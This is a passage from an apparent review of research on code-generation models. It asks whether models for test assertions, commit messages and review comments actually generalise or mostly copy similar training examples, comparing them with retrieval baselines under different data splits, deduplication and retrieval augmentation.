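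Their final system, Integration, uses the adapted assertion if it seems compatible with the new test. Otherwise, ATLAS writes one from scratch. Sun and colleagues later examined why Integration worked and built a successor, EditAS. They used both Data_old, which keeps the original filtering, and Data_new, which restores the cases it removed.

| System | Exact match, Data_old | Exact match, Data_new |
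|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 31.42% | 21.66% |
| Plain retrieval | 36.26% | 37.90% |
| Retrieval with word-based replacement | 40.97% | 39.65% |
| Retrieval with neural replacement | 43.63% | 40.53% |
| Integration | 46.54% | 42.20% |
| EditAS | 53.46% | 44.36% |

Plain retrieval beat ATLAS by 5 points on the filtered data and by 16 points on the fuller data. The filter had favoured ATLAS by removing tests that required tokens it could not generate. Retrieval can produce these unusual tokens when a stored assertion already contains them.

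Even the smaller lead may understate retrieval's advantage. ATLAS scored 31.42 percent on labelled code, but the examples that Sun and colleagues show from Data_old are original code. If they scored retrieval on original code, its 36.26 percent is more fairly compared with ATLAS's 17.66 percent.

On Data_old, ATLAS did better than plain retrieval on only one type of assertion, `assertNotNull`, by 51 to 38 percent. This type only checks that a value exists, so the network doesn't have to predict the expected value. On Data_new, retrieval did better on this type too, by 47 to 30 percent.

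### Where retrieved assertions stop working

An exact-match rate of 38 percent is far higher than any result on review comments. Assertions average only 12 or 13 tokens and follow a fixed grammar, and the same few checks recur in many tests. Sun and colleagues counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each retrieved assertion. On Data_new, 38 percent needed no change, 27 percent needed one to five changes, and 23 percent needed more than ten, which for an assertion of average length amounts to writing a new one.

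The middle group seems ideal for adaptation, since the retrieved assertion is almost right. The next table gives the success rate of neural replacement, calculated from Sun and colleagues' counts. It covers only the cases where Integration kept the adapted assertion instead of using ATLAS.

| Changes needed | Correct, Data_old | Correct, Data_new |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 15.2% |
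| 2 | 49.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 1.5% |
| More than 5 | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Success drops sharply when the retrieved assertion needs any change. On Data_new, 92 percent of the correct assertions in this group were unchanged copies. The system also made 130 correct assertions wrong by changing them.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, adaptation had a higher success rate when two tokens were wrong than when one was, especially on Data_old. One possible reason is that a variable can occur twice in an assertion, so a single correct replacement fixes both places. Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation works best when only one token is wrong, but this is true only of the total number of cases fixed.

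On Data_new, the system left 89 percent of its wrong assertions as it had retrieved them. It edits an assertion only if some token in it is missing from the new test, so it doesn't fix one that checks the wrong thing using names that all appear in that test. It also can't add or delete tokens, so it can't repair an assertion that needs an extra argument.

EditAS removes both restrictions. It aligns the new test with the retrieved one, marks each token as kept, inserted, deleted or replaced, and gives these marks and the retrieved assertion to a neural network, which writes the final assertion. This raised exact match over plain retrieval by 17 points on Data_old but by only 6 on Data_new. The network can only use tokens from its vocabulary, the new test or the retrieved assertion, and Data_new probably contains more assertions that need other tokens.

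### A pretrained model overtakes retrieval

*Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the familiar-names problem. A test creates a change record for an ontology (a structured vocabulary) and should check that the record's identifier exists, with `assertNotNull(record.getOntologyID())`. Retrieval by Jaccard similarity found a test of the same class that uses the same long names but compares two records, and copied its assertion, `assertEquals(record1, record2)`. Neural replacement left that assertion unchanged. EditAS wrote `assertNull(record.getOntologyID())`, which has only one wrong token but checks the opposite of what the test should check.

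Zhang and colleagues' system, RetriGen, generated the correct assertion for this example. It fine-tunes CodeT5 with a retrieved assertion as extra input, which it finds using both shared tokens and neural vectors. Here it retrieved a test for a different class that also checks that values exist. RetriGen's exact match rate was 64.09 percent on Data_old and 51.22 percent on Data_new.

CodeT5 without any retrieved assertion provides the more useful comparison between copying and generating. It reached 58.71 and 48.19 percent, compared with 36.26 and 37.90 percent for plain retrieval. It also beat EditAS, which starts from a retrieved assertion. ATLAS, like CodeT5, writes assertions from scratch, but CodeT5 got about twice as many right. CodeT5 is a larger and newer type of network and was pretrained on millions of functions, so this comparison can't separate the effects of design and data.

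These figures also imply that CodeT5 succeeded where plain retrieval failed on at least 22 percent of the tests in Data_old and 10 percent in Data_new, or about 3,500 and 2,700 assertions. The true shares are higher if CodeT5 missed any tests that plain retrieval got right. CodeT5 therefore can't be reproducing only the assertion of the nearest neighbour by Jaccard similarity. It could still have reproduced assertions from other training examples, as a lookup with a better measure of similarity would.

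CodeT5 might also have seen some of the tests during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because CodeSearchNet, on which CodeT5 was pretrained, contains no test code. But Hong and Baik note that CodeT5 was also pretrained on other GitHub repositories, and the assertion data come from GitHub too. Zhang and colleagues were stricter with large language models. They excluded CEDAR, which prompts OpenAI's Codex with similar examples, because they could not check whether Codex had seen the test set during training.

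## Experiments that change how similar the training and test data are

Removing the test items' close neighbours from the training set should lower a retrieval baseline's score, and the score of a generative model that works by lookup should fall by about as much. If a model's score falls much less, the model has learned something it can apply to unfamiliar changes.

A large fall in score is harder to interpret, because removing a project's earlier commits also removes examples of its names and message conventions, which a model would need even if it composed every message from scratch. The fall therefore shows that the model depends on similar examples, but not that it copies them.

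### Searching one project or all the others

Etemadi and Monperrus measured how much NNGen depends on the project a commit comes from. The cleaned version of Jiang and colleagues' data doesn't record the project, so they searched for each message among the original 2 million commits and assigned it the project of the first match. They checked 30 matches by hand and found 29 correct. The incorrect match was for the message "Fix typo", which could come from almost any project.

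They then ran NNGen as usual and noted where each copied message came from.

| Source of the copied message | Test commits | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Same project | 1,520 (60%) | 13.13 |
| Another project | 949 (38%) | 3.29 |
| Unknown | 52 (2%) | 7.03 |
| All | 2,521 | 9.30 |

These figures average the BLEU scores of individual messages, so the overall score is lower than the 16.42 that Liu and colleagues calculated over the whole test set. Messages taken from the commit's own project scored four times as high as messages from other projects. But NNGen takes a message from another project only when it finds no closer match in the commit's own, so the 949 commits may be unusual ones that any search would handle badly.

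A second experiment avoided this problem by running three versions of NNGen on the same 1,665 test commits, all from projects with more than 50 training commits.

| Projects searched | BLEU-4 | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.06 | 28.5 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Same project only | 17.64 | 28.8 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Other projects only | 2.68 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The score fell by 84 percent when the training data excluded the commit's own project. Excluding every other project instead raised the score by 0.58, although the median project had only about 100 of the collection's 22,112 training commits. This gain is too small to show that other projects do harm, but they clearly added nothing useful. Messages from other projects shared 10.8 percent of their words with the reference but only 2.9 percent of their two-word sequences, so much of the overlap probably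 consists of common words such as "add" and "fix".

Etemadi and Monperrus then concluded, much more broadly, that "no technique is able to do significant and fruitful cross-project learning", because searching one project had beaten NNGen and NNGen had beaten the neural networks. This doesn't follow, and they ran no neural network under these conditions. A hypothetical network could score 14 with all the training data, below NNGen's 17.06, and still score 8 without the commit's own project, well above NNGen's 2.68.

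### A neural network without its own project

Tao and colleagues ran the missing experiment a year later, though their aim was to learn how well a model would work on a new project. In each of five languages, they trained a translation-style network by Loyola and colleagues on a target project's own commits, on commits from other projects, and on both. They tested each version on the same commits from the target project. The table gives the network's BLEU scores.

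| Training data | Java | C# | C++ | Python | JavaScript | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other projects only | 6.27 | 5.03 | 2.52 | 1.61 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Target project only | 9.35 | 28.82 | 8.47 | 7.28 | 18.33 | 14.45 |
| Both | 10.28 | 40.04 | 8.45 | 7.41 | 18.92 | 17.02 |

Without the target project's commits, the network scored 79 percent lower than it did with both. In the other study, the score of NNGen, which copies from the nearest neighbour, fell by 84 percent. The data differ, so the comparison is rough, but the network seems to depend on similar training data almost as much as copying does.

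The last two rows test the claim about cross-project learning. Adding training data from other projects raised the average by 2.6 points, and Tao and colleagues recommend doing so. But C# accounts for 87 percent of the gain, and the average for the other four languages rose only from 10.9 to 11.3. Etemadi and Monperrus were therefore roughly right about this network in most languages, though their argument didn't establish it. The gain in C# may come from related projects that share code or message templates. In that case lookup would improve too, but Tao and colleagues did not run NNGen in this experiment.

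### Splitting the data by date or by project

Tao and colleagues also compared five systems on MCMD under three data splits. The table gives B-Norm scores averaged over the five languages, with the fall from the random split in brackets.

| System | Random | By date | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 (−45%) | 5.97 (−67%) |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 (−22%) | 8.61 (−49%) |
| Loyola and colleagues' network | 14.18 | 8.41 (−41%) | 6.46 (−54%) |
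| Jiang and colleagues' network | 14.12 | 6.82 (−52%) | 5.83 (−59%) |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 10.69 (−18%) | 7.76 (−40%) |

CoDiSum is a network that processes both the structure and the text of the changed code. Its published average by date is 11.17, but that figure repeats its JavaScript score, and the five scores average 10.69.

NNGen fell from first place to third on the split by date and to fourth on the split by project. Jiang and colleagues' network lost more than NNGen on the split by date, although Tao and colleagues write that NNGen lost the most. PtrGNCMsg and CoDiSum, which can both copy words from the new diff into the message, fell the least. The two networks that cannot copy fell by 41 to 59 percent, about as much as NNGen. This fits the idea that generation helps most when a message needs a name that no stored message contains.

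The scores by project are too low to support a firm ranking. B-Norm adds one to some of its counts, so a six-word message that shares only one word with a six-word reference scores 19.3. NNGen's average of 5.97 could arise if three in ten messages shared one word with their reference and the others shared none. PtrGNCMsg's 8.61 could arise in the same way if between four and five in ten messages shared one word.

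The averages also hide differences between languages. On the split by project, NNGen still had the best score in C#, at 9.89, but scored only 3.90 in C++. An extended version of the study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Commit Message Generation*, adds CoRec and the pretrained model CodeBERT, and finds that METEOR and ROUGE scores generally fall too.

Most of these data sets contain only short diffs and messages. In *Is It Hard to Generate Holistic Commit Message?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built HORDA, a data set with no length limits and with manually labelled test data. They compared seven methods within and across projects. Within projects, the retrieval method beat the generative models that had no pretraining. They say this contradicts earlier research, but it agrees with NNGen's lead on the random split of MCMD. Pretrained models did better than generative models without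 pretraining.

### Is a split by project a fair test?

*ATOM* (2019), which introduced a system that combines generation with retrieval, argues that splitting by project may not suit commit messages, because the changes in one project may never occur in another. The system still beat its baselines on splits by project and by date. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to predict everyday performance, since developers usually have their project's history. But a test for lookup needs commits without similar examples in the training data, and splitting by project supplies them.

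*CommitBench* reports that Transformer models scored only slightly lower on its data when the split was by project instead of random, and concludes that such splits are optional if the data are diverse enough. The small difference is weak evidence that the models generalise, because CommitBench has few commits per project. According to *CoCoRerank* (2026), it has 1.66 million commits from 71,676 projects (an average of 23 each), while MCMD has about 2.25 million from 500 (an average of 4,500 each). Even a random split of CommitBench probably leaves many test commits with few neighbours from their own project, so splitting by project removes few more.

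### The same test functions with different training sets

A new data split usually changes the test items along with the training data, so part of any drop in score may come from harder test items. In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made three splits of a collection of Java functions (at random, by project and by date). To keep item difficulty the same, they compared models trained under two splits using only functions that were in both test sets. They also cut every training set to 50,879 functions and removed test functions that exactly duplicated a training example.

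One task was to name a function from its code. Code2Vec, a neural network, can only return whole names from the training set, as a retrieval baseline would, but it isn't a retrieval baseline because it learns how to choose. Code2Seq composes a name from parts, so it can produce one that isn't in the training set. For names, the table gives F1, which combines the share of the output's parts that are correct with the share of the reference's parts that the output includes.

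| System | Task and score | Random split | Split by project | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Names, F1 | 57.9 | 16.7 | 71% |
| Code2Seq | Names, F1 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 29% |
| DeepComHybrid | Comments, BLEU | 45.0 | 11.4 | 75% |
| Seq2Seq | Comments, BLEU | 53.8 | 13.7 | 75% |
| Transformer | Comments, BLEU | 58.1 | 14.1 | 76% |

As expected, Code2Vec, which reuses stored names, did better than Code2Seq, which composes names, when the training set included functions from the same project. Without those functions, Code2Seq did much better, mainly because it got parts of names right. Exact match fell from 42.7 to 6.5 percent for Code2Vec and from 17.6 to 7.6 percent for Code2Seq, and the difference between the two lower scores was not statistically significant.

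The three comment models also compose their output token by token, yet their scores fell as far as Code2Vec's. The transformer's exact match dropped from 41.1 to 1.7 percent. A model that wrote each comment from scratch would rarely match a whole comment, so most of the 41.1 percent probably came from comments that recur within a project. Removing near-duplicates didn't change Nie and colleagues' main findings, so nearly identical functions can't be the whole explanation. They didn't run a retrieval baseline on comments, so we can't tell whether its score would have fallen further.

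Splitting by date made much less difference. On the functions shared by the random and date splits, the transformer's BLEU score fell by 14 percent, from 65.6 to 56.3, and Code2Vec's F1 fell by 12 percent. In Tao and colleagues' test, the same change of split lowered scores by between 18 and 52 percent. The tasks differ, but some of the larger drop may have come from testing on different commits.

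### Removing duplicates

Researchers can also remove close neighbours one by one, whatever their project or date. In the cleaned version of Jiang and colleagues' data, Tao and colleagues found that 16.02 percent of the test messages also occur in the training set, and that 5.16 percent of the test examples match a training example in both message and diff. These exact duplicates explain only a small part of NNGen's score, because even if it scored 100 on all of them, it would still average about 19 on the rest, compared with 23.07 overall.

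The collection made for CoDiSum has no duplicates between its training and test sets. It also leaves out messages of fewer than three words and commits that change no source code, which probably made it harder in other ways. NNGen, which copies messages from the training set, scored 9.07 on it, 61 percent less than on the cleaned data. Jiang and colleagues' network again fell almost as far, by 57 percent to 9.37, while PtrGNCMsg, which can take words from the diff, fell by only 33 percent, to 12.71.

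*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured how near-duplicates affect other tasks. Its duplicate check compares the names and fixed values in two files, such as variable names and text strings. Two files count as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 when repetitions are ignored and above 0.7 when they are counted. Across ten public collections, 5.7 to 77.8 percent of the test examples would have a near-duplicate in the training set after a random split. In a large Java collection, the share was 24.1 percent after a random split and 8.9 percent after a split by project, so even separate projects share many near-duplicate files.

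Allamanis then scored trained models on test sets with and without these near-duplicates.

| Task | Score with near-duplicates | Score without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next name in a file | 17.7% | 8.6% | 51% |
| Naming variables | 55.0% | 34.4% | 37% |
| Naming functions, F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12% |
| Describing Python functions, BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

Accuracy fell most on names. When the first model predicted every kind of token, including brackets and keywords, its accuracy fell by only 11 percent. Enlarging that model widened the gap between the two test sets, so duplicates may make a larger model look better because it can memorise more. Allamanis recommends including a nearest-neighbour baseline, since an unexpectedly good score for copying can reveal duplicates. The study doesn't report such a baseline, so we can't compare these drops in accuracy with the drop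 for copying.

Removing duplicates only within the training set hardly affects a retrieval baseline, which needs just one copy of an example to find it, but it can help a generative model. Allamanis found small gains on most tasks. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing repeated passages from web pages that contain code raised a language model's average score over five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40.

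### Near-duplicates that filters miss

It is hard to remove every close neighbour. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured repetition in 306 public projects. The full history of a typical project contains the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, because each edit leaves most of a file unchanged. Removing exact duplicates eliminates none of these copies, since no two versions are identical, and a standard near-duplicate filter still leaves about two copies.

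This affects tests of large language models, which are increasingly trained on project histories. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, consists of real bug fixes, and Chopra found that a typical fix survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Data sets of commits have a similar weakness. Chopra notes that CommitBench removes commits with identical diffs, but this would miss a change that a developer repeats with a different file name.

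Filters based on shared text can also remove too much or too little. *CIDR* (2026) describes a filter that removed every training file with 13 consecutive tokens in common with a benchmark solution. The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, but 380 of the 907 matched a single task whose solution uses a common way of dividing a list. *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a training exercise that asked for the same function as a HumanEval benchmark item and used the same example, but had a differently written solution. A filter that compared only solutions could have missed it.

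### Scores grouped by similarity

The most informative report would show how scores change with similarity, rather than rely on a single cut-off for near-duplicates. Researchers would measure how similar each test item is to its nearest training example, group the items by similarity, and report the scores of the generative model and the retrieval baseline for each group. This requires no retraining. As similarity falls, the generative model's scores should fall along with the baseline's if the model works by lookup, but increasingly exceed them if it has learned more than that.

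None of the studies above reports this for both a generative model and a retrieval baseline. Etemadi and Monperrus group scores by the neighbour's project, but only for NNGen. Allamanis separates test sets with and without near-duplicates, but only for trained models. Nie and colleagues compare a system that reuses names with one that composes them, but under a few training conditions rather than across a range of similarity levels.

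Sun and colleagues use the finest bins, but they group test assertions by how many edits the retrieved assertion needs. Copying it unchanged is therefore always right in the bin with no edits and always wrong in the others. These bins are useful for studying how well a system adapts an assertion, but they don't show how success depends on input similarity, which is all a tool can measure before it answers.

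In one example, the new test checks `toURLs`, which converts a list of files into URLs, and the retrieved test checks `toFiles`, which does the reverse. The copied assertion checks that `files.length` is zero, when it should check `urls.length`. Because only one token is wrong, the example belongs near the top of a scale based on how similar the answers are, even though the two functions do opposite things. Such cases are especially useful for detecting lookup, because a model that relies on the retrieved assertion should copy the wrong token. EditAS, which receives the retrieved assertion, corrected the token in this example.

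ATLAS was right for 46.3 percent of assertions with fewer than 15 tokens but only 17.9 percent of longer ones. If longer assertions also tend to have more distant neighbours, length alone could explain a decline in accuracy across the bins. Researchers would need to compare assertions of similar length to rule this out.

The similarity measure matters too. BM25 scores are unsuitable for sorting test items because they aren't comparable between diffs. Cosine or Jaccard similarity would work, but a neural model may have benefited from a neighbour that shares few words with the new diff. Repeating the analysis with vectors from a neural encoder would help to detect such neighbours. Researchers can't search the full training data of most large language models, so an item in the lowest-similarity bin may still have a close neighbour they don't know about.

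## Experiments that give the generator the closest example

In another kind of experiment, researchers keep the test set unchanged but give the generative model the most similar training example along with each new input. They then measure how much this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, improves the score. If the model had already absorbed its training set, the example should add little. A large gain means that the example contained useful information that the model had not retained or could not access from the new input alone.

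This reasoning works only if the neighbour comes from the model's own training data, since an example from elsewhere may be new to the model. An example also shows what a typical answer looks like, which can raise BLEU even if its content is irrelevant. Giving the model a random example instead measures this effect. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the model may already have learned what the neighbour contains or may have failed to use it. Knowing the score for copying the neighbour helps in that case.

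### Choosing between a copied and a generated message

The simplest way to combine retrieval and generation is to produce both answers and pick one. *COME* (He, Wang and Wang, 2023) generates one commit message with CodeT5 and copies another from the commit with the most similar diff. A trained classifier then chooses between them.

Choosing between generation and copying for each commit can help only if the two methods succeed on different commits. A gain from choosing is therefore evidence that the generator does more than copy the nearest neighbour.

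COME scored 9.2 percent higher on automatic metrics than the best earlier systems. Each of its three main components, including the choice between messages, contributed between 5.2 and 8.7 percent, so that choice explains only part of the gain. In Wu and colleagues' test on MCMD, COME also scored well above both NNGen and CCT5, which only generates messages.

### Steering the decoder

*Context-Aware Retrieval-based Deep Commit Message Generation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) presents CoRec, a translation-style network that uses its own encoder to find the training diff nearest to the input diff. CoRec then processes both diffs and combines the two sets of word probabilities at each step, so words that suit the retrieved diff become more likely in the new message.

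In one example, a developer added the Java annotation `@SideOnly(CLIENT)` and wrote the message "Add missing SideOnly in BaseMod". A network without retrieval generated "fix up missing in server", which omits the rare word "SideOnly". The retrieved message, "fix unneeded SideOnly in QuadTree", includes that word but names the wrong class and describes the opposite problem.

CoRec processes the neighbour's diff but not the message stored with it, so any useful word this adds to the output must come from what the network learned in training. If the neighbour's diff helps, the network had learned something that it did not use when given only the new diff.

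Wang and colleagues report that CoRec beat NNGen by 19 percent and PtrGNCMsg by 64 percent on BLEU. However, they also trained the network to continue from its own earlier output, and these figures don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of retrieval. In a later test on a filtered version of MCMD, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RACE*, found that CoRec beat NNGen's copying in C++ and JavaScript but lost to it in Java, C# and Python.

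Shi and colleagues' own system, RACE, learns during training how to use a neighbour. It encodes the new diff, the neighbour's diff and the neighbour's message, and then calculates a weight from the two diffs:

λ = σ(W × [average vector of the new diff, average vector of the neighbour's diff])

W is learned in training, and the function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. RACE multiplies the vectors of the neighbour's message by λ and those of the new diff by 1 − λ, then passes both to the decoder. A neighbour that seems unsuitable should get a low λ and therefore have little influence.

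The table gives B-Norm scores for two of the five languages. RACE starts from CodeT5's pretrained weights, so fine-tuned CodeT5 is the closest comparison without retrieval.

| System | Information used | C# | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | Copies the neighbour's message | 22.15 | 16.06 |
| CodeT5 | New diff | 22.21 | 17.99 |
| CoRec | New diff and neighbour's diff | 18.41 | 15.09 |
| RACE without the weight λ | Both diffs and neighbour's message | 21.33 | 19.44 |
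| RACE | Both diffs and neighbour's message | 26.33 | 21.79 |

RACE beat generation alone by about 4 points in both languages, and it beat copying by 4.2 points in C# and 5.7 in Python. Its neighbours came from the data CodeT5 was trained on, so CodeT5 had not made full use of those examples. RACE also has three encoders, and the extra capacity may explain some of its lead.

Without the weight, adding the neighbour lowered the C# score to 0.9 points below CodeT5's. The neighbours were still useful, since RACE gained a lot from them when it could weight them. A model that doesn't improve when given a neighbour may therefore still lack the information that neighbour contains.

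Shi and colleagues added the same retrieval method to four existing models. BLEU rose by 43 percent on average for Loyola and colleagues' early network, but by only 11 to 16 percent for three pretrained models. The smaller gains could mean that pretrained models retain more of their training examples, or that they need less help to write a good message. Using three to nine neighbours instead of one made little difference.

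In one example from the RACE paper, the retrieved message was `Revert "Filter out unavailable databases"`. RACE dropped the word "Revert", which gave the right message for the new diff, while NNGen would have described the opposite change. But a revert normally comes after the commit it undoes, so the retrieved example was probably committed later and would not have been available to a developer writing the new message.

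### Putting the neighbour in the prompt

In *RAG-Enhanced Commit Message Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the neighbour's diff and message directly into the model's input. Their system, REACT, finds the neighbour with a mixture of BM25 and neural vectors. They fine-tuned four pretrained models to use the example and prompted three large language models with it. On the Java dataset made for CoDiSum, the example raised CodeT5's BLEU score from 6.24 to 9.68, Llama 3's from 2.40 to 4.84 and GPT-4o's from 2.57 to 3.89.

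The gains were much smaller on ROUGE-L, at 5 percent for CodeT5 and 1 percent for GPT-4o. Gemma, the smallest of the three language models, gained on BLEU but lost 28 percent on ROUGE-L.

This is weaker evidence of what CodeT5 had retained, because REACT searches 1.6 million commits from CommitBench instead of the data used to fine-tune CodeT5. The two collections also overlap. REACT skips a retrieved diff that is identical to the new one, but the same commit with slightly different formatting would pass this check, and the generator would then receive the reference message. Zhang and colleagues did not score the retrieved messages. NNGen scored 3.09 on the same test set, but it is a different retriever, so we can't tell how much REACT improved on copying the message it retrieved.

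In CoRaCMG, Xiong and colleagues take the example from the same project. They tested five large language models on 10,000 Apache commits and scored the output with Google BLEU. Adding one example raised GPT-4o's score from 9.12 to 17.24 and DeepSeek-R1's from 9.87 to 17.42, but GPT-4.1's only from 9.76 to 12.26. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, the score rose from 18.76 with one example to 21.52 with five, with smaller gains after the third. They did not report what copying the example would have scored.

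Much of CoRaCMG's gain seems to come from wording. Three people rated the messages for 370 commits on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's messages averaged 3.19 for correctness without the example and 3.16 with it, although their BLEU score rose by 89 percent. DeepSeek-R1 improved the most on correctness, from 3.65 to 3.81.

Retrieving examples only from earlier commits may also reduce the gain. CAMGen, the later system by Xiong and colleagues, has this restriction and adds other information about the project. In Java, C++ and Python, it gained 1.7 to 3.5 BLEU points with DeepSeek-V3.2 over the same model given only the diff. CoRaCMG gained 3.6 to 5.3 points in those languages with DeepSeek-V3. The commits and models differ, so the restriction may explain only part of the difference. CAMGen also ran with GPT-5.4, but without a diff-only comparison, so it remains unclear how much newer models gain.

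### Random examples as a control

*When More Retrieval Hurts* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested random examples on review comments. Its system, RARe, gives a language model the comment attached to the nearest training example, but not the code the comment refers to. The tests used Tufano and colleagues' Java functions and Li and colleagues' diffs in nine languages.

The table compares their BLEU-4 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, with those for REACT's fine-tuned CodeT5. Scores are comparable only within a row.

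| Model and data | No example | Random example | Nearest example | Copying the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, commit messages | 6.24 | 6.05 | 9.68 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comments on diffs | 5.84 | 11.29 | 12.32 | 9.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comments on Java functions | 5.12 | 10.88 | 12.96 | 12.33 |

For Llama, a random comment produced 84 percent of the gain on diffs and 73 percent on Java functions. Llama tended to describe what the code does, whereas reviewers write short criticisms. Any real comment can show the model what kind of text to write. CodeT5 had already learned how commit messages are usually written through fine-tuning, so a random example didn't help it, and its gain must have come from the neighbour's similarity to the new diff. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Wu and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, also did much better with similar examples than with random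 ones.

On the Java functions, RARe beat copying by only 0.6 BLEU points and tied with it on ROUGE-L, at 8.67. CommentFinder scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L, at 8.81, although Meng and colleagues write that RARe did best on all three metrics. On the diffs, RARe beat copying by 2.6 BLEU points.

They also fine-tuned Llama on the training data that supplied the neighbours, which tests more directly what a model retains. Adding the neighbour to the prompt then raised BLEU by only 0.2 points on diffs and 1.1 on Java functions. It seems more likely that the model made poor use of the neighbour's comment than that it had already absorbed most of what the neighbour offered. With the neighbour in its prompt, fine-tuned Llama scored just 9.19 on the Java functions, whereas repeating the neighbour's comment would have scored 12.33.

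The prompted model scored lower when it was given more retrieved comments. On diffs, its score fell from 12.32 with one comment to 11.76 with three and 10.81 with five. On Java functions, it fell from 12.96 to 11.74 and then 10.80. On both, five similar comments did slightly worse than one random comment. Meng and colleagues suggest that several comments can repeat or contradict one another. Leaving out the code that the retrieved comments describe may add to the problem, because the model can't compare that code with the new function.

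### From no examples to eight

Hong and Baik's test on review comments fits the original reasoning better, because they fine-tuned every generator on the same functions they retrieved neighbours from. The table gives exact match, and the number of correct rare words before and after adding examples with their code.

| Generator | No examples | Comments only | Comments with code | Correct rare words |
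|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 1.71% | 2.53% | 3.01% | 3,489 → 3,856 |
| CodeT5 | 1.39% | 2.40% | 2.90% | 3,080 → 3,247 |
| CodeReviewer | 1.23% | 2.32% | 2.76% | 2,703 → 3,352 |
| Tufano and colleagues' T5 | 0.87% | 2.01% | 2.54% | 3,238 → 3,917 |
| AUGER | 1.10% | 2.32% | 2.46% | 3,073 → 3,472 |

Including the code helped every generator, even though it left room for fewer examples. The models may have used the code to judge whether a retrieved comment also applied to the new function.

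Hong and Baik then varied the number of examples given to CodeT5. Exact match rose from 1.39 percent with no examples to 2.56 percent with one and 2.90 percent with eight. The first example added 1.17 points, or about 196 more matched comments in the test set. CodeT5 had already trained on these neighbours, but it could not produce the additional matches until it was given the neighbour again, which is good evidence that training had not made it an effective lookup.

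The smaller gain from later examples is less informative, because in many cases the model probably never saw them. The input could hold only 512 tokens. A new function averages 171 tokens and a retrieved function with its comment averages 193, so a typical input had room for fewer than two complete examples.

The same limit casts doubt on one of Hong and Baik's illustrations. For the function that could leave a file open, CodeT5+ with retrieval wrote "Use try-with-resources", which was the reviewer's point. They credit the retrieved examples, but the ones they show with that term ranked 10th, 16th and 20th, so those probably didn't fit in the input. The term occurs 279 times in the training comments, so the model could have learned it there.

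Adding retrieved examples improved the generators far more than the combined models improved on copying. The best combined model matched 3.01 percent of comments, compared with 2.80 percent for CommentFinder, a difference of only 35 functions. Three of the five combined models scored below UniXCoder-IR, which finds neighbours with the same encoder and matched 2.79 percent, so they would have matched more comments by repeating the first one they received. The models rank differently on BLEU, where CodeReviewer with examples scored highest, at 13.52, and CodeT5+ fell slightly below both retrieval baselines, at 12.39.

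The lead of 35 functions would be statistically significant only if the combined model, CodeT5+, also matched at least about 70 percent of the comments that CommentFinder matched by copying. If it matched fewer, the lead could be due to chance.

### Mixing in neighbours at every token

kNN-LM retrieves neighbours afresh for each token, instead of once for the whole answer. Khandelwal and colleagues introduced it in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020). For every position in the training text, they store the vector that the language model computed for the preceding context, together with the token that came next. When the model is about to produce a token, the program finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and mixes two probabilities:

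p(w) = λ × pₛ(w) + (1 − λ) × pₘ(w)

pₛ(w) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours followed by w / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours

Here pₘ is the model's own probability for token w, pₛ is the probability based on the stored neighbours, and dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i. The fixed weight λ sets how much the neighbours count. If the model gives "encode" a probability of 0.10 after `json.` and the neighbours give it 0.70, then with λ = 0.25 the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.25.

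Khandelwal and colleagues stored the model's own training text, so the neighbours added no new data. On Wikipedia articles, the mixture reduced perplexity (2ᴴ for a cross-entropy of H bits) from 18.65 to 16.12. The model could identify which stored contexts were relevant, but it had evidently not made full use of its training text.

In *Domain Adaptive Code Completion via Language Models and Decoupled Domain Databases*, Tang and colleagues (2023) built a variant for code completion that stores only the tokens the model predicts wrongly. It improved the completions of both CodeGPT and UniXcoder. Because the stored code comes from the target project or field, the gain may come from information that is new to the model as well as from better access to information it already had.

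### Copying the neighbour or adapting it

A model that scores higher when given a neighbour may have copied the whole text, borrowed its phrasing, or detected something in the new input that it would otherwise have missed, and the score alone can't distinguish these. Hong and Baik, Meng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their models repeated the retrieved text. Sun and colleagues provide the closest measurement in their work on test assertions. Most of the correct answers from neural replacement on Data_new were unchanged copies, but this may not apply to models that write freely.

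Individual cases show that models can adapt a retrieved message. In a test on the Electron project, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diff that removed the function `UnSetVar`. Without an example, it wrote "Remove UnSetVar function and method binding from Environment API". With the retrieved message "chore: remove unused hash function", it wrote "chore: remove unused UnSetVar function", changing only the function's name. The developer also described the function as unused, but the model could have copied that word from the example without checking.

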